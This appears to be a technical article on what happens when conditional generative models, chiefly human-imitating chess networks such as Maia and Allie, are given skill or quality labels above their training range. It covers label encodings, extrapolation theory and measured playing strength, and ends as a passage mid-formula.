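# Asking Generative Models for More Skill or Quality Than Their Training Data Contain

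## What it means to ask for more skill or quality than the data contain

A conditional generative model produces text, images, game moves or designs to fit an input. In some of these models, the input includes a conditioning label, a value that specifies how skilled or how good the output should be, such as a chess rating, a target score or a "good" tag. The labels in the training data cover only a limited range of values, called the training range, but a user can enter a value above it.

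Suppose a network has learned to predict the moves of human chess players rated up to about 2600, and someone sets its rating input to 3500. No human has ever been that strong. The network will still play a move, and the question is how good the move will be.

The example is close to a real system. Maia Chess offers a program that learned to play like a human, rather than to win, at any level from 600 to 2600 on the rating scale of the online chess site Lichess. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest model in the family, Maia-3, whose rating input runs from 0 to 5000 and so accepts 3500. The paper calls the 5000 end "engine-level", but Maia-3 learned from human games, none of which show what a 5000-rated move looks like. The ceiling of 2600 is a simplification, since the Maia-3 data include some games by stronger players, but the same researchers put the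 strongest humans near 3000, so 3500 is still well outside the data.

A model of this kind has learned only to predict what people do. If a higher label makes the model play better than any person, then a predictor of human work, given a well-chosen label, could produce work that no human has produced. One proposal for using language models is based on that hope. If a higher label doesn't have this effect, it only selects among levels that people have already reached.

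### How training ties the output to the label

The model $p_\theta(x \mid c, y)$ gives the probability of an output $x$ given a context $c$ and a label $y$, where $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights. In chess, $x$ is the next move, $c$ is the game so far and $y$ is the rating. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built a model of this kind, Allie, in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. They put both players' ratings before the record of each of 91 million games and trained the network to predict every next move.

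Training lowers a loss, a number that adds up the model's errors over all $n$ examples:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid c_i, y_i)$$

Allie's loss has one term for the move played and two others for the players' thinking time and the result of the game. If the model gave the played move a probability of 0.5, that move adds about 0.7 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. The quality of the move does not affect this term. When a 1200-rated player blunders away a queen, the blunder is the correct prediction for a label of 1200. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of the older model Maia-2, states the objective as matching human play at a given level, including mistakes.

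Now sort the sum by label. With $N(y)$ examples at label $y$, and an average error of $\ell_y(\theta)$ on them,

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{y} N(y)\,\ell_y(\theta)$$

Each $\ell_y$ is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies with which players at that rating choose each move. Training therefore pulls the model towards a definite target at 1500, where games are plentiful, but at 3500 $N(y)$ is zero and the term drops out of the loss. Two networks that agree on every label up to 2600 have the same loss even if, at 3500, one plays brilliantly and the other gives its pieces away. How a trained network plays at 3500 depends instead on other things, such as its random starting weights and how the rating is encoded as numbers.

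Image models can meet some requests that fall outside their training data and fail at others, and which ones they meet can vary between training runs. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), researchers trained diffusion models (image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step) to draw a requested number of objects, then asked for counts outside the training range. One model usually got 1, 8 and 9 right but almost never 0, for which it drew one to three objects. Among three runs with different random seeds, one failed on every outside count except 0, for which it left the frame empty. Poor training does not explain the failures, because the model fitted every count in its data.

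The edge of the range is rarely sharp, either. Strong players are scarce, so $N(y)$ becomes small well before it reaches zero, and the loss constrains the model less as the label rises. Both chess projects try to balance the data across ratings. Maia-3's sampler takes at most ten games per rating bin from each chunk of 20,000 games, and most bins are 100 points wide. High ratings are still scarce. Monroe and colleagues found that only 205 of the 884,049 positions in Allie's test set were rated above 2850.

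Some formal treatments build the limits of the training data into the task. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) requires a model to match the true distribution only for conditions like those in its data, and adds a warning score that should be much higher for all other conditions. *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* (2022) studies designs $x$ with a measured score $y$. It requests better designs by keeping $p_\theta(x \mid y)$ exactly as trained and feeding it larger values of $y$. The paper says it is unclear how well this works for values much larger than those in the training data, so it selects models with a separate measure of how well each one extrapolates.

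### Requested level and delivered level

The label that a user types in is the requested level. The delivered level is what the output turns out to be worth when someone measures it independently of the label. Chess makes that measurement fairly easy, because the whole purpose of an Elo rating is to predict results. If a win counts 1 and a draw ½, a player rated $R_a$ has this expected score against a player rated $R_b$:

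$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_b-R_a)/400}}$$

For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.316, and E = 1/1.316, or roughly 0.76. The stronger player should therefore score about 76 points in 100 games. The expected score depends only on the difference between the ratings. A player whose true rating is 3500 would be 900 points above a 2600-rated player and should score more than 99 points out of 100, which gives some idea of how demanding the opening request is.

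The formula can also be inverted to calculate a model's playing level from its score. A model that scores 24 points in 100 games against 2600-rated opponents has played at about 2400, regardless of the rating in its label.

Researchers often call Lichess ratings "Elo", which can be misleading. According to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*, the site uses a later system called Glicko-2, while FIDE, the international chess federation, uses Elo. A rating only compares players within one pool, so Lichess and FIDE ratings aren't directly comparable, and Lichess ratings are often higher. Zhang and colleagues note that 2500 is the 99.6th percentile of Lichess players, but they also call it grandmaster level, which is a threshold from FIDE's scale.

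### Four results above the training range

The figures in this table are invented. They assume that the training data average about 1600 and go no higher than 2600, and that the model performs exactly at the level given in the label, up to 2600.

| Result | Delivered at request 2000 | At 2600 | At 3000 | At 3500 | The games at 3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 2000 | 2600 | 2850 | 3100 | Better than any player's in the data |
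| Saturation | 2000 | 2600 | 2600 | 2600 | Like those of the best players in the data |
| Reversion | 2000 | 2600 | 2100 | 1650 | Ordinary club chess |
| Exaggeration | 2000 | 2600 | 2500 | 2200 | Full of sacrifices, many of them unsound |

A model extrapolates if the level it delivers keeps rising as the requested level goes above the range in its training data. The delivered level can rise more slowly than the requested one, so delivering 3100 when asked for 3500 still counts.

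Under saturation, the delivered level stops rising at or below the level of the best training examples. Designers sometimes build this in. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) sorts ratings into categories and puts all players rated above 2000 in the highest one, so requesting a rating of 2100 has the same effect as requesting 3500.

In reversion, the model treats the unfamiliar label as uninformative and drifts towards average output, although the direction of the drift depends on the model's components. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) froze the weights of a strong chess network and added a component that steers it with written prompts, including prompts that name a rating. Their data contained no ratings below 600. When they requested ratings far below that, the play partly reverted towards stronger moves, which they attributed to the frozen network. A system of this design could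 also drift towards stronger moves when asked for ratings above the range in its data, and that drift would be easy to mistake for extrapolation.

Exaggeration occurs when the features that distinguish high-labelled examples grow stronger but the output gets no better, or gets worse. Suppose the strong players in the data sacrifice pieces more often than the weak ones. A network that simply continues this trend past a rating of 2600 will sacrifice even more often, whether or not the position justifies it. *Controllable Generative Adversarial Network* (2017) shows the same mechanism in a harmless form. It trained a face generator with a "smiling" label that was always 0 or 1, then raised the label to 3, expecting a "perfect-smile face", and judged from the pictures that the model handled this well. Exaggeration is acceptable there because a higher "smiling" label is supposed to mean more smile,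 but strengthening the features that tend to accompany a high rating may not improve the play.

Measured strength will not separate reversion from exaggeration, because it falls in both. Someone has to look at the games.

The same model can also give different kinds of result as the requested value increases. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, a model trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 drew proper circles with radii from 3 to 24, and one trained on radii from 11 to 26 drew them from 7 to at least 32. Beyond such limits, the large circles became square-like. Requests for a circle far from the centre failed differently. At the greatest requested distances, the circle usually appeared just outside the training range, well short of the requested position, which is close to saturation.

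### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Two other settings can change how well the model plays while the label stays the same, so anyone crediting a result to the label has to account for them first. One is temperature, which governs how a program picks from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program draws moves in proportion to their probabilities, and at lower values it chooses the most probable move more often. Lowering the temperature can strengthen play, because many blunders are moves to which the model gave only a small probability.

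Search chooses a move by looking ahead at where possible continuations lead, and it can find good moves that the network would not have played on its own. In online games against players rated about 2500, with the label set to match the opponent, Allie played at a level of 2136 when its moves were sampled and 2528 when the same model used a form of search, a gain of nearly 400 points with no change of label.

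With those settings held fixed, there are three things to find out:

- whether the model delivers the requested level inside the training range;
- whether it responds sensibly to a label outside the range;
- whether its output beats the best training example.

Even within the range of its training data, a single model can match the requested skill more closely at some levels than at others. Zhang and colleagues measured Allie without search at 1134 against 1100-rated opponents, very near the requested level, but at only 2136 against 2500-rated ones. A model can predict moves well and still fall short in this way, because the loss averages over moves while one bad move can lose a game.

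A model that misses the requested rating within the range of its training data may still respond sensibly to requests above that range. Suppose a model always plays 400 points below a high requested rating. It plays at 2200 when asked for 2600, which is within the range, and at 2500 when asked for 2900, which is above it. Its play improves as the request rises, but even when asked for 2900 it is no stronger than the best players in its data.

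The reverse also happens: the image model fitted every count in its training data and then failed on counts outside it. Regular behaviour inside the training range is therefore weak evidence about behaviour outside it. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised Maia-3's rating input from 700 to 2500 with every weight fixed and found that the network's internal computation shifted steadily at each step of 100 points. All of those settings lie inside the training range, so the result does not show what happens at 3500.

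The model in the saturation row of the table matches the requested rating inside the range of the training data and arguably responds sensibly outside it. If a model has only seen people play, steady play at 2600 is a reasonable response to a request for 3500, but it does not beat the best players in the data.

A model can also outperform its training data without being given an unfamiliar label. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier chess model that, at a low temperature, played at a higher level than the games it had learned from. A model that succeeds in this way could still fail completely at a setting of 3500. Similarly, a program with a powerful search might play at 2800 when the user requested 1500, outplaying everyone in its data but missing the requested level.

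For a design with a measured score, "the best training example" is a single item. A chess rating, however, belongs to a player and averages over many games, some far better than others, so beating the best example has to mean scoring more than half against the strongest players in the data rather than playing one brilliant game. The comparison also depends on where the data end. Maia-3's highest training bin includes everyone rated above 2600, with no upper limit, so a measured level of 2700 would not show that the model had outplayed the people it learned from.

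## How a network responds to a label value it has not seen

A network computes with lists of numbers, so a rule must convert a conditioning label into such a list before the label can affect the output. This rule, called the label's encoding, largely determines what a request above the training range can do. Maia-2, Allie, Maia-3 and UniMaia all accept chess ratings, but their encodings turn a request for 3500 into very different numbers.

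### Separate categories

Maia-2 stores one learned vector (a list of numbers that training adjusts) for each rating group and looks up the vector for each player's group. *Playing Dumb* reports 11 groups, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The intervals Tang and colleagues give make 12 groups, but the top group starts at 2000 in both counts.

All values above 2000 share one vector, so requests for 2100 and 2800 retrieve the same vector, and no amount of training could change that. A request for 2800 therefore produces a blend of the habits of everyone above 2000, most of whom are probably much closer to 2000 than to 2800.

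Tang and colleagues used categories because play does not change in proportion to rating, and because players of similar strength tend to make similar mistakes, so grouping them helps the model generalise. Finer categories would raise the ceiling but create other problems. Zhang and colleagues considered a separate vocabulary item for every rating from 500 to 3000 but rejected the idea because there were too few games at each exact rating, and separate items would not show that a gap of 5 points is smaller than a gap of 500. An extra item for 3500 would be worse still. With no games at that rating, training would never adjust the item's vector, and the network would receive more or less random numbers.

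### A line through two learned vectors

Allie instead learns only two vectors, $e_{\text{weak}}$ for a rating of 500 and $e_{\text{strong}}$ for 3000, and mixes them to represent any rating $k$:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}$$

Almost every game now helps to train both vectors, which gets around the shortage of games at individual ratings. Monroe and colleagues used the same mixture in Maia-3 but put the two anchors at 0 and 5000, so that $\gamma = (5000-k)/5000$. The formulas give these weights:

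| Requested rating | Allie, weak | Allie, strong | Maia-3, weak | Maia-3, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1500 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2600 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 3000 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3500 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 5000 | −0.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 1 |

For a rating of 3500, Allie's formula gives $\gamma = -500/2500 = -0.2$ and $1-\gamma = 1.2$. The mixture is then $e_{\text{strong}} + 0.2\,(e_{\text{strong}} - e_{\text{weak}})$, which lies past the strong vector by a fifth of the distance between the weak and strong vectors. Maia-3 uses weights of 0.3 and 0.7 for the same rating, so its mixture lies on the segment between its two anchors.

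That might suggest that 3500 is a safer request in Maia-3, but the anchors are really just a choice of units. Take a trained copy of Allie and read off its vectors for 0 and 5000, which are $1.2\,e_{\text{weak}} - 0.2\,e_{\text{strong}}$ and $-0.8\,e_{\text{weak}} + 1.8\,e_{\text{strong}}$. If those become the new anchors, Maia-3's weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give

$$0.3\,(1.2\,e_{\text{weak}} - 0.2\,e_{\text{strong}}) + 0.7\,(-0.8\,e_{\text{weak}} + 1.8\,e_{\text{strong}}) = -0.2\,e_{\text{weak}} + 1.2\,e_{\text{strong}}$$

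This is the vector Allie had before. The request now lies between the anchors, and the network plays exactly as it did.

The important factor is how far the requested rating is from the ratings in the training games. If those ratings run from about 600 to 3000, Maia-3 has trained only with weights between 0.12 and 0.6 on the strong vector, so a weight of 0.7 is outside the range it has seen. The strong vector, which corresponds to a rating of 5000, has always been mixed with the weak one during training.

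### A raw number

A designer can also feed the rating in directly as a single number. Monroe and colleagues note that this would have given Maia-3 the same representational capacity, and the algebra is short. Write $s = k/5000$ and $d = e_{\text{strong}} - e_{\text{weak}}$, so that $e_k = e_{\text{weak}} + s\,d$. When the next layer multiplies this vector by its weight matrix $W$, the result is

$$W e_k = W e_{\text{weak}} + s\,W d$$

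The first term is a constant and the second is $s$ times a fixed list of weights, so together they are what a layer computes from a single numerical input. The researchers chose vectors because they can also be used for other purposes, such as representing an individual player's style.

An out-of-range request therefore causes the same problem for Maia-3's encoding as for a raw number. One input becomes larger than it ever was in training, and the encoding does not stop the output from changing with it.

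### Digits and words in a prompt

UniMaia receives the player's rating as text, in prompts such as "You are an anonymous white player rated 1800". A language model converts the prompt into vectors that steer the chess network. The language model can process any string of digits, so 3500 needs no special treatment. But no formula places "3500" beyond "2600", so the model has to learn from examples that ratings form a scale.

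Siu and Istead varied the prompted rating from 0 to 3400 in four positions, one each from the early opening, late opening, middlegame and endgame. They then repeated the test from the starting position, with prompts naming four different openings. Move probabilities were very similar at neighbouring ratings and shifted gradually across the scale. They fluctuated locally, especially in openings with many reasonable continuations, and those for the English Opening varied more than the others between ratings of about 400 and 1300.

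UniMaia's training data covered ratings from 600 to about 3400, so the test went outside that range only at the bottom. The test also measured smoothness rather than strength, so a model that got steadily worse above some rating would pass. The middlegame prompt describes the player as "a beginner" at every setting, which contradicts the rating when it is near 3400.

A prompt's wording can affect the network's response a good deal. Adding a full stop to "Open with the English Opening" noticeably changed the move probabilities. After 1. e4 c5, the opening's defining move was the most probable with the prompt "Play the Alapin Sicilian" but only the second most probable with "Open with the Alapin Sicilian". About a third of the instruction templates in training began with "Play", and none began with "Open". A prompt can therefore be unfamiliar in its phrasing as well as in the rating it specifies,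 so anyone testing a rating of 3500 would need to keep the phrasing fixed.

A comparison by Siu and Istead gives some indirect evidence of how UniMaia might respond to an unfamiliar high rating. Across 256 examples, they found that UniMaia's internal state was more similar to that of the strong, frozen chess network inside it when the players' ratings were higher (a correlation of about 0.4). Strong play seems to need less steering away from the frozen network, so it is plausible that UniMaia would drift towards stronger moves at unfamiliar high ratings, as it did at very low ones.

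### Continuing in a straight line

General research on how neural networks behave outside their training data has found two patterns that appear to conflict. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied feedforward networks, which pass their input through a stack of simple layers. Most of its experiments used ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

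A tiny invented network shows why ReLU units matter. Suppose it estimates a player's blunders per game from a rating $r$ in thousands:

$$B(r) = 8 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(r-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(r-2)$$

The estimate is 8 at a rating of 1000, 4 at 2000 and 2.8 at 2600. Each unit adds one bend to the graph, and after 2000 there are no more bends, so the estimate falls by 2 for every further thousand points. It reaches 1 at 3500, which is believable, and −1 at 4500, which is impossible.

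Any ReLU network has a finite number of bends and must eventually become straight. Xu and colleagues found that trained networks do so almost as soon as they leave the data. They trained networks on known functions, then fitted straight lines to the predictions along directions leading away from the origin. The fit, measured by $R^2$ (1 is a perfect line), was always above 0.99. They also proved a version of the result. Starting from a point $t\mathbf{v}$, far out in a direction $\mathbf{v}$, and going a further distance $h$,

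$$f(t\mathbf{v} + h\mathbf{v}) - f(t\mathbf{v}) \to \beta_{\mathbf{v}}\, h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

where the slope $\beta_{\mathbf{v}}$ depends on the direction and the training data. The proof covers infinitely wide two-layer networks under idealised training, but the experiments showed the same behaviour across different depths, widths and learning rates.

A straight line is the correct continuation only if the true relationship is linear. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions well when the training data covered every direction from the origin, but the errors grew much larger when the researchers restricted some inputs to one sign or held one constant. Chess data are unlikely to have such full coverage, since top players rarely reach the positions that beginners do and many combinations of rating and board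 are missing.

One quantity in chess is linear by design. Rearranging the Elo formula gives

$$\ln\frac{E}{1-E} = \frac{\ln 10}{400}\,(R_a - R_b)$$

so the log-odds of the expected score rise in a straight line with the rating difference. A network that predicts results could in principle continue this line correctly. No such law governs the choice of moves. A model might correctly forecast that a 3500-rated player will win, and still choose poor moves for that player.

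Straight-line continuation affects move choice more than the blunder example suggests. A move-predicting network gives each move a score, and the move's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. If the scores continue in straight lines, the odds between two moves change by a constant factor for every extra 100 rating points. Suppose the odds of a sacrifice over a quiet move are 1 to 4 at a rating of 2000 and 1 to 2 at 2600, so they double every 600 points. At 3500 they are $0.5 \times 2^{1.5}$, or about 1.4 to 1, and at 5000 they are 8 to 1.

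Strong players may choose the sacrifice because it is the best move or out of habit. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the result would be extrapolation in the first case and exaggeration in the second.

Other types of unit extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues found that networks of tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, extrapolate well when the target is a tanh curve and the training range is wide enough, but not on other functions. If a rating enters the network through tanh units, raising it eventually has no further effect, so using these units is another way for a designer to build in saturation.

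Some generative models continue a trend when given a numerical label outside their training range. *Generating Physically Plausible Parachute Dynamics with Deep Generative Modeling* (2026) describes a model trained on parachute motion at wind speeds of 15 and 25 knots. At requested speeds of 10 to 12.5 knots and 27.5 to 30 knots, the generated canopy position continued the shift seen between the two training speeds. However, two speeds cannot show whether the true relationship is curved, so a model that continues the line between them may or may not be following the physics.

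### Falling back to the best constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern. They trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, including noisy photographs and sketches of objects that the networks knew from photographs. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a small separate network to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The less familiar the inputs, the closer the predictions came to a single constant, which the researchers call the optimal constant solution:

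$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f, a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the correct answer for example $i$ and $\ell$ is the loss. This is the best answer a network can give without using its input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common kinds of object, this answer is a probability of 10% for each kind.

The constant depends on the loss, and it doesn't have to look like an average example. In one experiment, an agent's network predicted the reward for naming the object in a picture: +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward for any fixed guess is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, so the best constant policy is to abstain. The agent abstained more often as the pictures became noisier, while an ordinary classifier on the same task almost never abstained.

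Kang and colleagues traced the effect to how signals pass through the layers. The weights in a trained network respond mainly to a few directions that are common in the training inputs. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's biases, which are built-in constants, dominate the output. When the researchers computed what the later layers produce from the biases alone, the result was close to the optimal constant. They also found exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network, and they do not claim to know in general when the pattern will hold.

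Their inputs became strange as a whole, whereas a request for 3500 changes only the label. The board is still familiar, so the closest equivalent for a chess model would be the best prediction from the board alone:

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_y p(y \mid c)\, p(x \mid c, y)$$

Given a rating it has not seen, a network might revert to the average of the move choices of everyone who reaches the position, weighted by how often players at each rating reach it. It would then play ordinary moves when asked for a rating of 3500, and the user would see no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

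### Why the two patterns differ

The results are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Xu and colleagues let an input grow without limit along a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues limited the length of the inputs to 1 in their theory and studied unfamiliar directions.

Both patterns can occur in one network. The main theorem in Kang and colleagues' paper concerns ReLU networks without biases:

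$$f(x) = W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1} \cdots \sigma(W_1 x)\cdots)$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU function. Doubling $x$ doubles the output of every unit, so $f(2x) = 2f(x)$, and the network is exactly linear along every ray from the origin. The output grows when a familiar feature gets stronger and shrinks when an unfamiliar feature takes the place of a familiar one.

Raising a raw number or an interpolated rating strengthens an input that the network already uses, as shown by its different moves at 1200 and 2400. Just above the training range, the better guess is therefore that its behavior continues along a straight line. An untrained category vector is closer to the case Kang and colleagues studied, because it points in a direction the network was not trained to use. Digits in a prompt fall between these cases, because they combine familiar characters in an unfamiliar way.

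These are guesses, because neither group tested a generative model with a skill label, and the architecture can change the outcome. Allie started from the weights of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, whose layers rescale each vector to a standard size before using it. As the requested rating rises, the direction of Allie's rating vector gets closer to that of $e_{\text{strong}} - e_{\text{weak}}$, and the rescaling removes the vector's growing length. The network's response must therefore approach a limit at extreme ratings instead of continuing to change linearly. This argument doesn't establish whether the moves at that limit are good, or whether 3500 is extreme enough for the effect to matter.

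### Extrapolation that relies on an assumption

If the data do not determine the answer above the training range, a designer can add an assumption that determines it. Xu and colleagues argued that this explains why graph neural networks, which pass information between connected nodes, can solve some problems on graphs larger than any in training. The designers build the non-linear steps of the task into the architecture or the inputs, so the network has to learn only roughly linear pieces.

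Recent work on generative models applies related ideas to unseen combinations of labels. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) learns separate components of the relationship between inputs and outputs, then passes random noise through them to generate outputs for input values outside the data. *SEDGE* (2026) withheld every synthetic example in which one property was below 0.8 and another was above 1.0, then tried to generate that combination. The best approach learned to predict the properties from the output, assuming that the properties were independent given the output and that each depended on only some of the output's features. Models that dropped these assumptions did worse, and models that predicted the output from its properties, as Allie and Maia-3 do, were even more limited.

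Requesting a chess rating of 3500 is harder than the *SEDGE* test, where each property could take its requested value in training, but the two values never occurred together. No human game is labeled 3500, so the designer would need an assumption about how play changes along the rating scale. Tang and colleagues note that play does not change in proportion to rating, which counts against the simplest assumption.

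The outputs may not show that an assumption has failed. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* considers flow matching, a method that turns random noise into an output by moving it along a learned path. Given a condition unlike any in its data, a flow-matching model still produces coherent outputs that vary little from one sample to the next. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, networks trained to estimate their own uncertainty predicted a wider spread as inputs became more unusual. A flow-matching model's samples may not spread out in this way, so close agreement among them is not evidence that they match the user's request.

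## Chess models given a player rating, and how well they play at the top settings

Theory alone isn't enough to predict how a chess model will play when given a rating higher than any in its training data. Measurements of real models narrow the possibilities, but the highest rating requested in the main study was about 2500, which is still within the training range.

### From nine networks to one

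McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) introduced the first Maia in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They used the network design of AlphaZero, which had reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, but trained it on human games. The original Maia consists of nine separate networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in that band. A user who wants a stronger opponent switches to another network, so there is no rating input that could be set above the range in the training data.

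Like the later models, each Maia network learned to predict human moves rather than to win. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the AlphaZero method, can go from random moves to a rating of 3000 in 12 million games, so Maia's networks had enough games to become very strong if they had been trained to win.

Each network best predicted the moves of players rated in or near its own band, and the network for 1900-rated players reached a peak accuracy of 52.9%. For players rated above 1900, accuracy fell as ratings rose.

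Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each network plays above the rating band of the players whose moves it learned to predict. They compare Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

That effect seems to be much larger at the bottom of the range. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a hobby leaderboard, uses two of the Maia networks as fixed reference points, with Maia 1100 rated 1628 and Maia 1900 rated 1816. According to chessbenchllm, both ratings are based on thousands of long games on Lichess. The networks' training bands are 800 points apart, but their ratings differ by only 188. Maia 1900's rating is below its training band, but that comparison is loose because Lichess rates each speed of chess separately and the training data mixed several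 speeds. The 188-point difference is more reliable because both ratings come from the same pool.

Tang and colleagues replaced the nine networks with a single one, Maia-2, partly because the separate networks made inconsistent predictions. One network might predict that players at its level find the right move, and the next one up might predict a terrible mistake. In a random sample of positions, the probability of the correct move kept rising with the rating in 1% of positions with the original networks and in 27% with Maia-2. Even within the range of the data, a higher setting does not steadily raise the chance of the correct move in most positions.

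Allie is the most informative of these models here, because Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly it plays.

### How strongly Allie plays

The researchers put four versions of Allie on Lichess, along with Maia\*, which uses whichever of the original Maia networks is closest to the players' ratings. Over several weeks, the five systems played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people, who knew their opponent was a bot. In blitz, each player usually has three to five minutes for all their moves.

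Zhang and colleagues grouped the games by the human player's rating, in bins 200 points wide. For each bin $B$ they calculated a skill calibration error:

$$\mathrm{SCE}(B) = |\,\mathrm{SystemElo}(B) - \mathrm{HumanElo}(B)\,|$$

HumanElo is the average rating of the people in the bin, and SystemElo is the level the system actually played at, calculated from its score against those people. A system that scores 50% in every bin has zero error in each.

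| System | Rating label | How it chooses a move | Level against 1100-rated players | Level against 2500-rated players | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia\* | Nearest network, 1100 to 1900 | Network alone | 1251 | 2138 | 146 | 336 |
| Allie, sampled | Opponent's rating | Draws from the model's probabilities | 1134 | 2136 | 127 | 351 |
| Allie, greedy | Always 2500 | Most probable move | 1799 | 2260 | 328 | 677 |
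| Allie, fixed search | Opponent's rating | 50 search steps per move | 1180 | 2318 | 80 | 166 |
| Allie, adaptive search | Opponent's rating | 50 search steps on average | 1196 | 2528 | 49 | 95 |

The sampled version was more or less evenly matched with people rated below 2100. Against people rated above 2400, it scored only 11.1%. Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference gives

$$R_b - R_a = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{1-E}{E} = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{0.889}{0.111} \approx 361$$

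The paper's figure is 351 because it converts scores with a FIDE table instead of this formula. By either method, the model played at least 350 points below the level in its label.

This shortfall looks like saturation. It is not due to extrapolation, because Allie's training data, which are balanced across ratings, continue well above 2500. The model's playing strength had also begun to level off much earlier. It roughly kept up with opponents rated around 2000, but raising the requested rating another 500 points added perhaps 130 points of strength.

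Although the study is large, each level in the table would rest on fewer than 200 games if they were divided evenly among five systems and eight rating bins. A score of 11.1% from that many games is uncertain by very roughly 80 rating points in either direction. The shortfall is far too big to be noise, but smaller differences between the systems need more caution.

At their top settings, Maia\* and sampled Allie played about equally well, at 2138 and 2136. Maia\*'s strongest network had learned only from players rated in the 1900s, while Allie had learned from much stronger players and was given a label of about 2500. This suggests that the high label added little, although the comparison may be unfair to Allie, because Maia is designed to play the most probable move and this version of Allie sampled its moves. If Maia\* did play that way in the study, the better comparison is with greedy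 Allie, which reached 2260. The label of 2500 and the games of stronger players would then have added about 120 points.

The greedy version got ratings of 1799 and 2260 with the same label, although a player of fixed strength should get about the same rating from any group of opponents. The gap is possible because games against much weaker players are a poor measure of a strong player's level. Against 1100-rated opponents, a 2260-rated player is expected to score 99.9% and a 1799-rated player 98.2%, a difference of fewer than two points in 100 games. The 2260 estimate is more trustworthy because it comes from games against opponents who often beat the model.

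### Why the play falls short of the label

Sampling is the easiest explanation to test. It sometimes picks improbable moves that are blunders, but people blunder too. If the model's probabilities exactly matched how often 2500-rated players choose each move, sampling would reproduce their blunders at the right rate. Sampling makes the play too weak only if the model gives bad moves a higher probability than strong players have of choosing them.

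This could easily happen in sharp positions. Suppose one of two captures wins, the other loses a piece, and a 2500-rated player picks the right one 98% of the time. A network that can't reliably distinguish them learns to spread its probability over both, because the training loss is high for confident errors. If it splits the probability 70 to 30 in favor of the winning capture, the sampled version loses a piece in 30% of such positions, while the greedy version plays the winning capture.

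The sampled and greedy versions of Allie had almost the same rating label, near 2500, so the difference in their play comes mainly from sampling. Always playing the most probable move raised Allie's level from 2136 to 2260. This 124-point gain is about a third of the shortfall from the label, but it is not much larger than the uncertainty in the figures. Greedy Allie still lost 75% of its games against players rated above 2400.

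Small errors also add up over a game, and they matter more at high ratings. Suppose, for illustration, that 1100-rated people blunder on 5% of their moves and 2500-rated people on 0.5%, and that the model's blunder rate is one percentage point higher at both levels. Over 40 moves, the model makes 2.4 blunders instead of 2 at the lower level, which makes little difference. At the higher level it makes 0.6 instead of 0.2, three times as many, against opponents who know how to exploit them. The same flaw in prediction could therefore leave the model playing close to the requested rating at 1100 but well below it at 2500.

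This arithmetic fits the results but doesn't explain where the extra blunders come from. The players' comments offer a hint, though they are weak evidence because the players knew they were facing a bot. One player, rated 2038, told Zhang and colleagues that sampled Allie's loss of a piece "seemed to come out of nowhere" and wasn't a missed tactic. Another, rated 1940, sometimes saw no clear plan behind its moves.

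A shortage of games by strong players could be part of the problem, but it probably isn't the main cause, because search closed the gap at 2500 without any additional games. When Zhang and colleagues trained Allie on half of the games, its accuracy at predicting moves fell by 1.0%, while doubling the size of the network raised it by 0.3%. They concluded that the amount of data was the main limit, but those figures average over all ratings and measure prediction rather than strength.

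Strong players calculate several moves ahead and spend longer on difficult positions. But a network that plays its first choice does the same amount of computation for every move, a single pass through its layers.

Allie's search adds some looking ahead. It tries out promising continuations, judges each one by the network's own forecast of who will win, and shifts probability towards the moves that lead to good positions. With enough steps, it approaches the move probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

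$$\sum_a Q(s,a)\,\pi(a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

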